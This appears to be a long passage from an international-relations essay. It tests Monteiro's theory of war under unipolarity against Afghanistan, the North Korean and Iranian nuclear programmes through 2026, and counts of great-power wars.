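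After Karzai took office in December 2001, the Americans were fighting to keep his government in place and its alignment unchanged. That is defensive dominance if the new government counts as the status quo. Monteiro, however, dates the return to a defensive strategy to about a decade later, when Washington began to scale down its operations. His scheme has no rule for deciding when the results of an offensive war become the status quo, and the classification of nearly the whole war in Afghanistan depends on that.

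Geography is a further problem for Monteiro's account. He treats the invasion as part of American strategy in the Middle East, and argues that going on the offensive there did not provoke balancing because no state in the region could become a great power. But Afghanistan borders China and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, and the Americans supplied the war partly through bases in former Soviet republics. Monteiro warns in his book that offensive dominance in a region with rising major powers would lead them to balance. The reaction was mild, with no arms race, but it was still more than his account allows for. In 2005 Russia, China and four Central Asian states jointly asked Washington to set a date for leaving those bases, and Uzbekistan closed the one on its territory that year.

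### Does the mechanism fit?

In *Article Review 17*, Wohlforth (2012) found it hard to connect Monteiro's logic to the Taliban, al-Qaeda or the Bush White House. Most of the details support him. The Taliban were not building nuclear weapons, and no American ally was their regional rival. Before 2001 they were not resisting the unipole in general. They wanted American recognition and the UN seat, but refused Washington on one matter it cared about a great deal. Their recalcitrance, like Milosevic's, seems to have depended on what Washington demanded.

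The theory does better with its second route to war, in which a weak state misjudges what the unipole will tolerate. Omar similarly underestimated the danger, although he was testing whether Washington would tolerate his sheltering bin Laden rather than whether it would defend a border.

The Taliban also lacked a sponsor. Pakistan had supplied them with fuel, advisers and recruits, and its nuclear weapons make it a major power in Monteiro's ranking. But within days of the attacks its president, Pervez Musharraf, agreed to let the Americans use its airspace and supply routes. Monteiro expects major powers to behave this way, as Russia did over Serbia.

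It is less clear that unipolarity was responsible. As Wohlforth noted, any claim about its effects implies that events would have gone differently under a different distribution of power. If the Soviet Union had survived, American forces could not have flown from Uzbekistan, which was Soviet territory until 1991, and the campaign would have been much harder to mount. But it is hard to imagine Moscow going to war for the Taliban. Its army had spent the 1980s fighting Afghan guerrillas, including Omar, and few governments would have defended al-Qaeda's hosts that September. The attacks isolated the Taliban more than the distribution of power did.

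Unipolarity explains American ambitions after the victory somewhat better. With no rival to fear, Washington could spend years on the political system of a poor, landlocked country. Wohlforth thought the distribution of power allowed such interventions but did not dictate them. The student paper in E-International Relations similarly treats unipolarity as a necessary condition for nation-building and looks for the cause in how Bush and his advisers understood the attacks.

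### Groups without a state

In the discussion by Wohlforth and colleagues, Taliaferro asked whether a terrorist network with a safe haven, like al-Qaeda in Afghanistan between 1996 and 2001, counts as a minor power. Monteiro replied that it counts only if it captures a state or the territory of a failed one. He accepted as a self-imposed limitation that his theory does not cover a network that merely operates inside a country.

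The Taliban, not al-Qaeda, had captured most of Afghanistan, so under Monteiro's rule the theory covers the war of October 2001 but not the attack that caused it. Yet he uses that attack to explain why American strategy changed. The theory does not treat non-state groups as actors, but they can still change the unipole's calculation of costs and so its whole approach to a region.

There is good reason to treat a government and a group like al-Qaeda separately. A government has a capital and an army that a superpower can threaten, and it usually wants to stay in power. Al-Qaeda had little that missiles could destroy, and bin Laden probably welcomed an American invasion of a Muslim country. But Monteiro's theory helps to explain one of his grievances, the American troops who stayed in Saudi Arabia after the war over Kuwait. Defending the status quo in the Gulf provoked resistance from a private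 group as well as from states, and the group operated from Afghanistan, which Washington had largely ignored since the Soviet army left in 1989.

Under this rule, the Taliban stopped being a minor power when they lost Kandahar and became insurgents, whom the theory does not cover. They became a minor power again when they retook Kabul in 2021. By Monteiro's later standard, the interstate part of the war lasted about two months, but his 2011 article lists Afghanistan as an interstate war from 2001 "to the present".

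Wohlforth had already objected on these grounds. He pointed out that after the initial interventions, both Afghanistan and Iraq had internationally recognised governments that accepted American help against domestic rebels. These two counterinsurgencies accounted for well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990. A theory about states' incentives may explain how such wars start, but not most of the killing and spending.

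### From Bonn to the fall of Kabul

American commanders spent 2002 hunting for enemies who had mostly gone home or crossed into Pakistan. Afghan strongmen denounced their local rivals as Taliban, and American raids often hit men who had stopped fighting. Taliban figures who approached the new government that year ended up in American custody. Some of them might have agreed to live quietly, although nobody can know how many, or whether Omar would have let them.

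By 2006 the Taliban were fighting a serious insurgency from bases in Pakistan. *Unbeatable*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, attributes their recovery to their social resources and their ability to adapt militarily. Pakistan also helped by giving them a good place to hide, though it had not protected them in 2001. The United States could send drones over the border, and in 2011 it sent the commandos who killed bin Laden, but it would not invade a nuclear-armed country to root out the Taliban's leaders. Monteiro is right that a major power will rarely fight the unipole for a client, but Pakistan quietly sheltered one while taking American aid.

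The United States had about 100,000 troops in Afghanistan at the peak in 2010 and 2011. They could hold almost any place they chose, but the government they were protecting was corrupt and depended on foreign money. In February 2020 the Trump administration signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha, after excluding the Afghan government from the negotiations. The Americans agreed to leave within fourteen months, and the Taliban agreed to stop al-Qaeda from using Afghan soil to threaten the United States. President Joe Biden went ahead with the withdrawal but delayed it by a few months. The Taliban took their first provincial capital on 6 August 2021 and entered Kabul on 15 August, before the last American soldiers had gone.

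About 2,460 American service members died in the war. Researchers at Brown University estimate that it killed some 176,000 people in Afghanistan, including more than 46,000 civilians. They estimate that it cost the United States $2.3 trillion, which is roughly five hundred times the cost of the invasion.

The two-period model of preventive war treats victory as permanent, and Afghanistan suggests a correction. If a victory survives into the second period only with probability *s*, fighting now is worth *p*(1 + *ds*) − *c*. With the numbers used earlier for a minor power that has no sponsor and whose arming changes a lot, this is 0.8 + 0.9*s*, while waiting is worth at most 1.1. The unipole should therefore fight only if it thinks the victory has a better than one-in-three chance of lasting. The Taliban were not arming in the way the model assumes, but the same correction applies to any war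 meant to replace a government.

Afghans as a whole did not reject the order that the Americans defended. Nearly 70,000 Afghan soldiers and police died fighting for it, many times the American losses. But the Taliban could win without the country's support if they survived until the Americans left, and Washington, whose main interest was in al-Qaeda, was always likely to tire first. The American government's inspector for Afghan reconstruction later named the decision to withdraw as the most important reason the Afghan army collapsed. Twenty years of help had not produced a force that could fight, or believed it could fight, without American aircraft and contractors.

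The United States thus relied on a Taliban promise about al-Qaeda when it ended the war, though it had judged such promises worthless in 2001. In July 2022 an American drone killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's successor, at a house in central Kabul.

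## Nuclear programmes under a dominant power: North Korea and Iran to 2026

North Korea and Iran are better tests than the earlier wars of the first of Monteiro's routes to war, in which a weak state arms to protect itself and the unipole attacks before it can finish. Both spent decades on nuclear programmes that the United States opposed. Serbia and the Taliban had no weapons programme that worried Washington, and although Iraq had one in 1990, the coalition went to war over Kuwait, so none of those wars tests this route. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and the United States has never attacked it for doing so. Iran had no bomb when Israel and the United States attacked it in June 2025 and again in February 2026.

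### When a bomb becomes a deterrent

A poor country cannot build an army to match the American one. In the discussion by Wohlforth and colleagues, Monteiro argued that a state with nuclear weapons can ensure its survival without matching anyone's conventional forces. That is why nuclear weapons can put a state as poor as North Korea in the same rank as China.

The weapons have to be survivable, meaning an attacker cannot be sure of destroying them all first. A single bomb in a known bunker mostly gives an enemy a reason to strike quickly. If a state has several dozen warheads in tunnels and on mobile launchers, even a very successful first strike might leave enough to destroy a city. The unipole then loses the leverage Monteiro thinks it most wants to keep.

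A state needs years to build a nuclear-armed missile. It must first produce plutonium in a reactor or enrich uranium until about 90 percent of it is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Then it must design a warhead and fit it to a missile. A preventive war should be most likely during those years, because the state has already provoked the dominant power but does not yet have the protection it wants.

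Monteiro counted North Korea as a major power in 2011, when it had tested two nuclear devices but had not shown that it could put one on a missile. That was generous if the standard is whether its arsenal could survive an attack. If North Korea was already safe from attack, the reason was probably something other than its bombs.

### North Korea and the crisis of 1994

North Korea's programme dates from the 1960s, but the country had a patron for most of that time. In September 1990 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, went to Pyongyang to explain that Moscow was about to recognise South Korea. His hosts replied that North Korea would then have to provide for itself the kinds of weapons it had relied on the alliance for. Few if any governments have come closer to stating Monteiro's argument about lost sponsors. But North Korea had been running a plutonium-producing reactor at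 Yongbyon since 1986, so losing its Soviet patron can at most have made it more determined.

North Korea had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body. In 1992 inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal. In May 1994 it began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor. The rods contained enough plutonium for roughly five bombs.

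William Perry, the American Secretary of Defense, had a plan to destroy the Yongbyon plant from the air. He was confident that it would work but expected North Korea to respond by attacking the South. Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery, and that spring a North Korean negotiator had warned that the city could become a "sea of fire". American commanders estimated that the first ninety days of a war would leave 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops dead or wounded, not counting civilians. South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, later said he had told Clinton that he would not commit a single soldier to such a war.

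On 16 June 1994 Clinton was meeting his advisers about sending reinforcements to Korea when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang. Carter said that Kim Il-sung, North Korea's leader, would freeze the nuclear programme and hold talks. Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea stopped the reactor and let inspectors watch the fuel rods. In return, the United States promised fuel oil, steps towards normal relations and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs.

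North Korea's threat to Seoul deterred the United States in 1994, twelve years before the first North Korean nuclear test. North Korea would almost certainly have lost a war, so it was not a major power by Monteiro's definition, but it could do so much harm to an American ally that Washington preferred a deal. His ranking therefore leaves out a kind of protection that some minor powers have. This protection probably depends on geography, since few recalcitrant states have an American ally's capital within range of their guns.

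### From the agreement to the arsenal

The freeze lasted eight years, though neither side fully kept its promises. The power reactors fell far behind schedule, and Congress was reluctant to pay for the oil. In the late 1990s North Korea secretly acquired uranium enrichment equipment from Pakistan, which gave it another route to a bomb. American officials confronted it about this in October 2002, and the oil shipments stopped soon afterwards. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the NPT and extracted the plutonium from the fuel rods.

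Monteiro attributes the timing to the change in American strategy. In his account, North Korea avoided any open step towards a bomb in the 1990s because it knew this might provoke a preventive war, then hurried to get one after the United States went on the offensive in late 2001. President George W. Bush certainly gave it reason to worry when he grouped it with Iraq and Iran in an "axis of evil" and then invaded Iraq. But the secret purchases from Pakistan began under Clinton, when American strategy in East Asia was defensive by Monteiro's own classification. North Korea seems to have wanted a way to the bomb under either strategy and to have judged after 2001 that it could no longer safely wait.

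The war in Iraq also left the United States with fewer forces to threaten North Korea. In 2004, while North Korea was working on its plutonium, the Pentagon moved about 3,600 soldiers from South Korea to Iraq. This fits Monteiro's suggestion that a weak state has a better chance of arming while the unipole is busy elsewhere. However, the North Korean artillery facing Seoul would have given the United States just as good a reason for restraint if those soldiers had stayed.

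North Korea's first nuclear test, on 9 October 2006, yielded less than a kiloton, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's force. Five more followed, and the last, in September 2017, was probably a hydrogen bomb of at least 100 kilotons. That year North Korea also tested missiles with enough range to reach the American mainland. President Donald Trump threatened "fire and fury", then met Kim Jong-un in 2018 and 2019 without getting him to disarm. In 2022 North Korea passed a law declaring its nuclear status irreversible.

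The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had about 50 warheads at the start of 2025 and enough material for up to 40 more. In January 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, said the North was producing enough material for another 10 to 20 weapons a year. The number of warheads was presumably higher by the end of 2026, though outsiders have to infer it from satellite images and guesses about how well the plants run. North Korea now comfortably meets Monteiro's definition of a major power.

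### Libya's example

Libya made the opposite choice. It had revived a weak nuclear programme in 1995 and bought uranium-enrichment centrifuges from the same Pakistani network that supplied North Korea. In December 2003 its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to give up the whole programme, and the Americans flew much of the equipment to Tennessee. The invasion of Iraq probably helped persuade him, but so did sanctions. An American official who took part in earlier talks said Libya had already offered in 1999 to discuss its weapons.

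In 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi. NATO aircraft intervened under a Security Council mandate to protect civilians, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry said Libya's disarmament deal had been a way to prepare the country for invasion. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for packing up his nuclear equipment and handing it to the West.

They had an interest in saying so, and Gaddafi's programme had been years away from producing a bomb. He would have faced an uprising in any case. But it is hard to believe that NATO would have bombed his army so readily if he had had even a few nuclear weapons. The intervention made later American promises less credible, whether or not anyone had planned it in 2003, because a government deciding whether to disarm cares whether it will still be safe years later, and Gaddafi was attacked eight years after he agreed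 to give up his programme.

### Iran, from the Shah to the 2015 agreement

Iran started its nuclear programme in the 1950s, under the US-backed Shah. The programme sped up around the end of the Cold War, and Monteiro gives three reasons. Khamenei, whom he describes as pronuclear, replaced an antinuclear supreme leader in 1989. The 1991 war exposed Iraq's secret nuclear programme and left many more American forces in the Gulf. Monteiro gives the American presence the most weight, but Iran would have had a strong reason to want a bomb even if the Americans had left, because Iraq had recently fought it for eight years and used chemical weapons against its soldiers.

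In 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran has always said its programme is peaceful, but the IAEA and Western governments believe it had an organised weapons programme until 2003, as PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports. That date fits poorly with Monteiro's argument that the 2003 invasion of Iraq made Iran speed up. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in the autumn of 2003, mainly because of international pressure. But it went on to expand enrichment, which can produce fuel for power stations as well as for bombs. Iran seems to have responded to the danger by dropping the work that was hardest to justify and keeping the part that would later let it build a bomb quickly.

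For about a decade the United States tried to stop Iran's nuclear programme without a war. It imposed sanctions and worked with Israel to sabotage centrifuges using a computer virus. In a July 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers, Iran agreed to enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent, to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it and to accept close inspection. The limits lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. In exchange, the other parties lifted many of their sanctions.

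Critics objected that important limits would expire after ten or fifteen years, which in the bargaining model would only postpone the shift in power. But the United States, the stronger state, broke the deal long before then. Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, for which it had no convincing civilian use.

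### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. The same day, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. American and Iranian negotiators had been due to meet on 15 June.

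Israel attacked nuclear sites, air defences and missile bases, and killed senior commanders and more than a dozen nuclear scientists. It had no bombs heavy enough to reach Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. On 22 June American bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran had been firing missiles at Israeli cities since the first day. It answered the American strikes by launching fourteen missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, after giving enough warning that nobody was hurt. A ceasefire began on 24 June.

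Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, but the uranium Iran had already enriched is compact and easy to move. The IAEA estimates that before the attack Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. According to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, the agency and Western governments believe that most of this uranium survived, much of it probably in tunnels at Isfahan.

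These strikes are the closest case so far to the preventive war that Monteiro's theory predicts under defensive dominance. Monteiro wrote in 2011 that the United States would probably use force against Iran's programme if necessary, and that Israel might do so itself. Both did so fourteen years later. American intelligence had reported in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. But Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60 percent that it could have produced material for a bomb within weeks of deciding to, so the fear of a shift in power had a much stronger basis than it had with Iraq in 2003.

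### The war of 2026

The ceasefire lasted eight months. American and Iranian officials were again holding talks when the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, this time hitting targets across Iran. The first strikes killed Khamenei. Trump said the purpose was to change the regime and called on Iranians to overthrow their government. They did not, and Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him.

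Iran's response was far more damaging than in 2025. It fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases and allies around the Gulf, and it blocked the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which Gulf producers ship their oil. Fuel prices rose around the world. An American naval blockade followed a ceasefire in April, and a memorandum in June was meant to end the war, but fighting resumed on 8 July after Iran attacked merchant ships. By November the Pentagon put its spending on the war at $48.3 billion.

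By closing the strait, Iran showed that it could respond to an attack by seriously harming people outside its borders, as North Korea had only threatened to do to Seoul. In the bargaining model, the prospect of such harm should prevent a war, but only if the unipole expects it. Iranian leaders had threatened to close the strait for decades without doing so, and their mild response to the American strikes of 2025 may have persuaded Washington that another attack would also bring little retaliation.

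Iran has since tried to use the strait to get better terms. AFP's *Iran says in 'intensive' negotiations with US to avert war* (2026) described an offer to reopen it in exchange for ending the war and the blockade, releasing frozen assets and lifting oil sanctions. Iran's foreign minister also wanted fewer American troops in the region. On 4 December Iran's top security official said there would be "no exceptions" to the country's seven conditions, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Trump argued that the blockade made both a deal and new American attacks unnecessary, but said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes.

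Iran got little help from stronger states. Russia had signed a partnership treaty with it in January 2025 that did not promise to defend it, and China, the main buyer of its oil, sent no forces. AFP reported that China urged a peaceful resolution in November while Iran's security chief spoke with President Vladimir Putin. Serbia had received similar support from Moscow in 1999. China was far more powerful by 2026 than any American rival had been in 1999, so its absence suggests that a strong state will stay out of a distant war even when the world is no longer clearly unipolar.

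North Korea did better at finding a sponsor. In June 2024 it signed a mutual defence treaty with Russia, and it later sent troops to fight against Ukraine. Putin needed shells and soldiers more than a nuclear-armed friend, so North Korea's nuclear weapons probably did not win it Russia's support. Monteiro expects major powers to be reluctant sponsors, but one stuck in a long war may have something to gain from sponsorship.

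### What inspectors can still verify

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iran's declared enrichment plants and measured its stock of uranium. Iran suspended cooperation after that month's strikes, then agreed in Cairo in September on a way to restore inspections. It had taken no steps to carry out the agreement by November, when the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding access. Iran then formally ended the Cairo agreement, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* recounts.

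By late February 2026 Iran had let inspectors visit every undamaged site at least once, apart from a power station still under construction, according to CFJC Today's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended enrichment*. After the second war they saw even less. Following the June memorandum, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to go ahead, as Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported, but the fighting started again two weeks later. Murphy reported in November that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

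The agency has therefore lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. In June 2026 it told member states that it could not give the material's "size, composition or whereabouts", or say whether Iran had stopped enriching, according to All Israel News. It also does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether the plant contains nuclear material. Shafaq News noted that three months of war, fought partly to keep Iran from getting a bomb, had produced no major change in the agency's overall assessment.

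Iran blames its attackers for the loss of monitoring. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Western governments call this stonewalling, and Iran remains bound by the NPT. Uncertainty about the uranium is also one of the few bargaining advantages Iran has left. But Iran also says it fears that telling inspectors where the uranium is could help someone bomb it, and that fear is reasonable.

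If Debs and Monteiro are right that concealment makes preventive war likely, the strikes worsened the problem they were meant to solve. Washington knows that Iran has fewer working centrifuges than in May 2025, but it knows much less about where the uranium is and what Iran is doing with it.

### Did the strikes defend the status quo?

By Monteiro's definition, a unipole that keeps a weak state from getting a bomb is preserving the distribution of power. The American part of the June 2025 attack fits this fairly well, since the United States briefly attacked three nuclear sites and stopped when they were in ruins. Israel's wider campaign against commanders and missile bases went further than preserving the distribution of power, because it left Iran weaker than before.

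Whether the strikes defended the status quo depends on how it is defined. Iran had been enriching uranium for most of the previous two decades, and in 2015 the United States had agreed that Iran could continue within limits. By 2025 the United States was demanding that it stop. If the status quo was an Iran without a bomb, the strikes preserved it. If it was the 2015 agreement, the United States had already abandoned it in 2018, and the strikes enforced new terms that Iran had never accepted.

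The war of 2026 is easier to classify, at least at the start. The United States wanted a different government in Tehran, which makes it offensive dominance. It failed to get one, but the war changed all three parts of the status quo anyway:

- On the distribution of power, Iran lost much of its navy and many of its leaders.
- On alignments, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf monarchies, which had been trying to improve relations with Iran, ended up attacking it after it struck their territory.
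- On territory, Iran began claiming sovereignty over the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States had to escort tankers through a passage that had been open before the attack.

By the autumn, reopening the strait had become one of the main American war aims. The United States was trying to restore a status quo that its own offensive had broken.

The 2025 bombing destroyed buildings but left Iran's rulers with most of their uranium and a stronger reason to want a bomb. A unipole in that position can expect to strike again every year or two, and replacing the government may start to look like the only lasting solution. The limited preventive strike thus helped create the case for an offensive war eight months later, although Monteiro treats defensive and offensive dominance as separate strategies that a unipole chooses between.

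### Why have so few states started a programme?

In his review in Wohlforth and colleagues, Beckley objected that if unipolarity makes weak states want nuclear weapons, some should have started seeking them after 1991, yet no state had begun a new weapons programme. Every country that had ever sought a bomb, including each of Monteiro's recalcitrant states, had started under bipolarity. Beckley thought states seek nuclear weapons mainly because of local threats, which exist however many great powers there are.

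Monteiro answered that most if not all of the recalcitrant states (Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea) already had active programmes by the end of the Cold War. This is a fair reply, since a state cannot start what it is already doing, but it means that unipolarity can explain only why these states kept trying or tried harder, not why they first wanted a bomb. North Korea's warning to Shevardnadze and Libya's revival of its programme in 1995 are consistent with that weaker claim.

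Syria may be an exception to Beckley's rule, though neither man mentioned it in the exchange. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that the IAEA later judged was very likely a nuclear reactor. American intelligence believed that Syria had begun building it around 2001 with North Korean help. Israel had first asked Bush to destroy it, but he refused. If the reactor was the start of a weapons programme, then a recalcitrant minor power did begin one under unipolarity, and the unipole's ally, rather than the unipole itself, launched a preventive attack against it.

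With Syria included, there are five programmes to compare:

| State | Programme after 1991 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Stopped under sanctions and inspections | The United States invaded in 2003 |
| Libya | Revived in 1995, given up in 2003 | Rebels, with NATO air support, overthrew the government in 2011 |
| Syria | Probably built a secret reactor | Israel destroyed it in 2007 |
| North Korea | Tested a bomb in 2006 | No attack |
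| Iran | Enriched uranium to 60 percent but built no bomb | Israel and the United States attacked in 2025 and 2026 |

Of the two countries, only North Korea has built a bomb, and it is also the one that has escaped attack. Other governments have surely noticed this pattern. But North Korea's conventional threat to Seoul already made it too dangerous to attack in 1994, so its safety may have allowed it to build the bomb, rather than resulted from it. Its nuclear arsenal would matter more if it ever lost that conventional threat.

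The cases support Monteiro's claim about the conflict of interest better than his claim about how often it leads to war. Recalcitrant states wanted nuclear weapons, and the United States opposed them for decades, but it mostly used sanctions, sabotage and negotiation. American aircraft bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991 as part of a war over Kuwait, but the United States did not attack a country mainly to stop an active nuclear programme until 2025. Both major agreements held for several years, which suggests that the two sides could manage the commitment problem for a time. The agreements broke down around changes of government in Washington. A theory based only on the distribution of power leaves out how such changes can make promises unreliable.

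The threat of attack may help explain Beckley's observation. A government that started from nothing in 2026 would spend years in the position Iran was in, with a programme large enough to provoke an attack and no weapon to deter one. Most governments could not deter an attack in the meantime by threatening a nearby city, as North Korea could with Seoul. The strikes on Iran may therefore discourage new programmes but give a state that already has most of what it needs for a weapon a reason to finish quickly and in secret.

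## Did dominance make war more frequent?

Case studies can show how a dominant state gets into a war, but not whether dominance makes wars more common. In 2011 Monteiro also compared how often great powers fought in the multipolar, bipolar and unipolar periods, using data from the Correlates of War project, which covers wars since 1816.

### The count

His unit is the great-power year, which is one year for one great power. The year 1910 had eight, because there were eight great powers, and 2010 had one. He changed the dataset's list of great powers so that only the United States and the Soviet Union count from 1946 to 1989, and only the United States after that.

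| | Multipolar, 1816–1945 | Bipolar, 1946–1989 | Unipolar, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Great-power years at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| New wars per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |
| New wars per calendar year | 25% | 7% | 18% |

Monteiro measured the share of years at war and the number of new wars per great-power year, and unipolarity is by far the worst of the three systems on both. He found this especially puzzling because the United States is a democracy, and research suggests that democracies choose wars they can win and finish them sooner.

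Much of the contrast with the multipolar era comes from measuring war per great power. The bottom row divides the same wars by calendar years, and by that measure the multipolar era looks worse. It had a new war involving a great power about every four years, compared with one every five or six years after 1989. In an average year before 1946, 1.1 great powers were at war, compared with 0.6 under unipolarity. Monteiro's figures show how war-prone a typical great power was, which is a fair thing to measure, but a world with eight great powers has many more chances for one to be fighting. The Cold War is the calmest period by either measure, but only because the count excludes wars that the superpowers stayed out of.

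### What four wars and one country can show

Afghanistan accounts for eleven of the thirteen war years behind Monteiro's 59 percent, because he counts the whole war as interstate. Kuwait and Kosovo add one each, and Iraq adds none because it overlaps with Afghanistan. If we count only the years in which the United States was fighting another government, the total falls to four out of 22, or 18 percent, the same as in the multipolar era.

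That stricter count is probably fairer. The dataset lists colonial wars separately, so Britain's and France's long campaigns in Africa and Asia do not count toward the 143 years, while the American campaign against Afghan insurgents does count toward the thirteen.

The rate of new wars does not have this problem, since a war starts only once however long it lasts. Comparing the United States during and after the Cold War also removes differences in geography and political system between countries. Monteiro does not split his Cold War figures by country. But even if the United States had fought all three wars he counts in that period, it would have entered a new one in 6.8 percent of years, against 18.2 percent afterwards. It would have been at war in at most 14 of 44 years, or 32 percent.

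The rate of new wars therefore more than doubled, but the number of wars is tiny. If the American rate had stayed constant from 1946 to 2011, each of the seven wars would have had a one-in-three chance of starting in the last 22 of those 66 years. Four or more would have started in that period about 17 percent of the time by chance (10 percent if one of the three Cold War conflicts was Soviet and is excluded). Even this calculation treats the wars as independent, although the 2003 invasion of Iraq grew out of the war over Kuwait, and the attacks of September 2001 led to the wars in both Afghanistan and Iraq.

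Monteiro acknowledged in 2011 that the unipolar era was too short to test a theory of this kind. In his 2015 reply to reviewers, in the discussion by Wohlforth and colleagues, he went further and called comparisons between systems "futile", because wars are so rare that a proper test would need decades or even centuries more data. He is right, so the 59 percent figure shows little more than that the United States was often at war.

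### The most peaceful period on record?

Wohlforth answered the count in October 2012 with some exasperation, calling Monteiro's measure "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He wrote that unipolarity was "The Most Peaceful. Ever." He argued that people were living in the most peaceful time since the modern system of states took shape in the seventeenth century, judging by the number of wars, the number of people killed, the chance that any given state would be at war and the share of output that countries spent on their armed forces. He said the same was true of the probability that a person would die in organised violence, which he thought was perhaps the best measure.

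Monteiro counted how often the strongest country fights, while Wohlforth looked at how dangerous the world is for everyone. Both can be right if one country fights often against much weaker opponents while most others have stopped fighting. Wohlforth conceded that the period had not seemed peaceful to anyone in or around the American military.

Wohlforth had a better complaint about Monteiro's framing. Monteiro had said he would not assess whether unipolarity was more peaceful than other systems, but a few pages later he called it "the most conflict prone" system. Wohlforth argued that calling any system prone to war implies a comparison, since nobody expects a world of independent states to have no wars.

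But a low death toll under unipolarity does not show that unipolarity caused it. Nuclear weapons and the spread of democracy are obvious alternative explanations, and Wohlforth acknowledged that researchers disagree about the causes. Monteiro had already suggested in a footnote that deaths might have fallen partly because the United States chose to limit casualties by building armed forces that rely heavily on equipment. The best argument that polarity mattered is that the superpowers had made local wars deadlier by supplying both sides, as many historians of the Cold War believe, and that this would largely stop with only one superpower left.

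### The record to 2026

Armed conflict increased after Wohlforth wrote. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), every year since 2013 has been more violent than almost any earlier year since the Cold War. Its figures come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), the most widely used count of armed conflicts. *UCDP* (2026) reported 65 conflicts involving at least one government in 2025, the most since its data begin in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023.

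Those eight conflicts are not comparable with Monteiro's wars, because the Uppsala programme counts a conflict once it kills 25 people in a year, while the Correlates of War threshold is a thousand. Several of the eight, such as the clashes between Thailand and Cambodia, were short and fairly small. Thirteen conflicts of all kinds passed a thousand battle deaths in 2025, the most since 1992.

Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad 2026) puts deaths in battles involving governments at roughly 153,000, and the war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for at least 94,700 of these, more than three-fifths. Armed groups and governments killed another 76,500 people in deliberate attacks on civilians, mostly in Sudan. American forces were not fighting in Ukraine or Sudan, so most of this violence falls outside Monteiro's count.

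Extending his count through 2026 puts the United States at war in 24 of the 37 years since the start of 1990, or 65 percent, if the Afghan war ran until 2021 and the 2026 war with Iran is a fifth war. If only fighting against other governments counts, the total is five years, or 14 percent. Five new wars in 37 years is a rate of 13.5 percent a year, somewhat lower than in 2011 but about twice the highest possible American rate for the Cold War. These figures leave out the June 2025 strikes on Iran and smaller operations, such as the raid that seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, at the start of 2026.

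The rise in violence fits Wohlforth's view that unipolarity kept the peace only if unipolarity ended first. China's rise may have ended it at some point in the 2010s, before the bloodier years that followed. If the world is still unipolar, unipolarity has coincided with some of the least violent years on record and some of the most violent, so it cannot explain much about either.

### Is the world still unipolar?

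Most scholars and officials now think the world is no longer unipolar. Brooks and Wohlforth disagree, but they conceded in a passage quoted in the Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* that there is perhaps "no more widely accepted truth about the world today". Those who think unipolarity has ended disagree about what has replaced it. Lind (2024), in *Back to Bipolarity*, argued that a country can be a great power without matching the leading state, and that China is by most measures a superpower while Russia and India are not even great powers. Toft (2025), in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, also describes a world moving towards two poles, the United States and China. The American scholar Emma Ashford prefers "unbalanced multipolarity".

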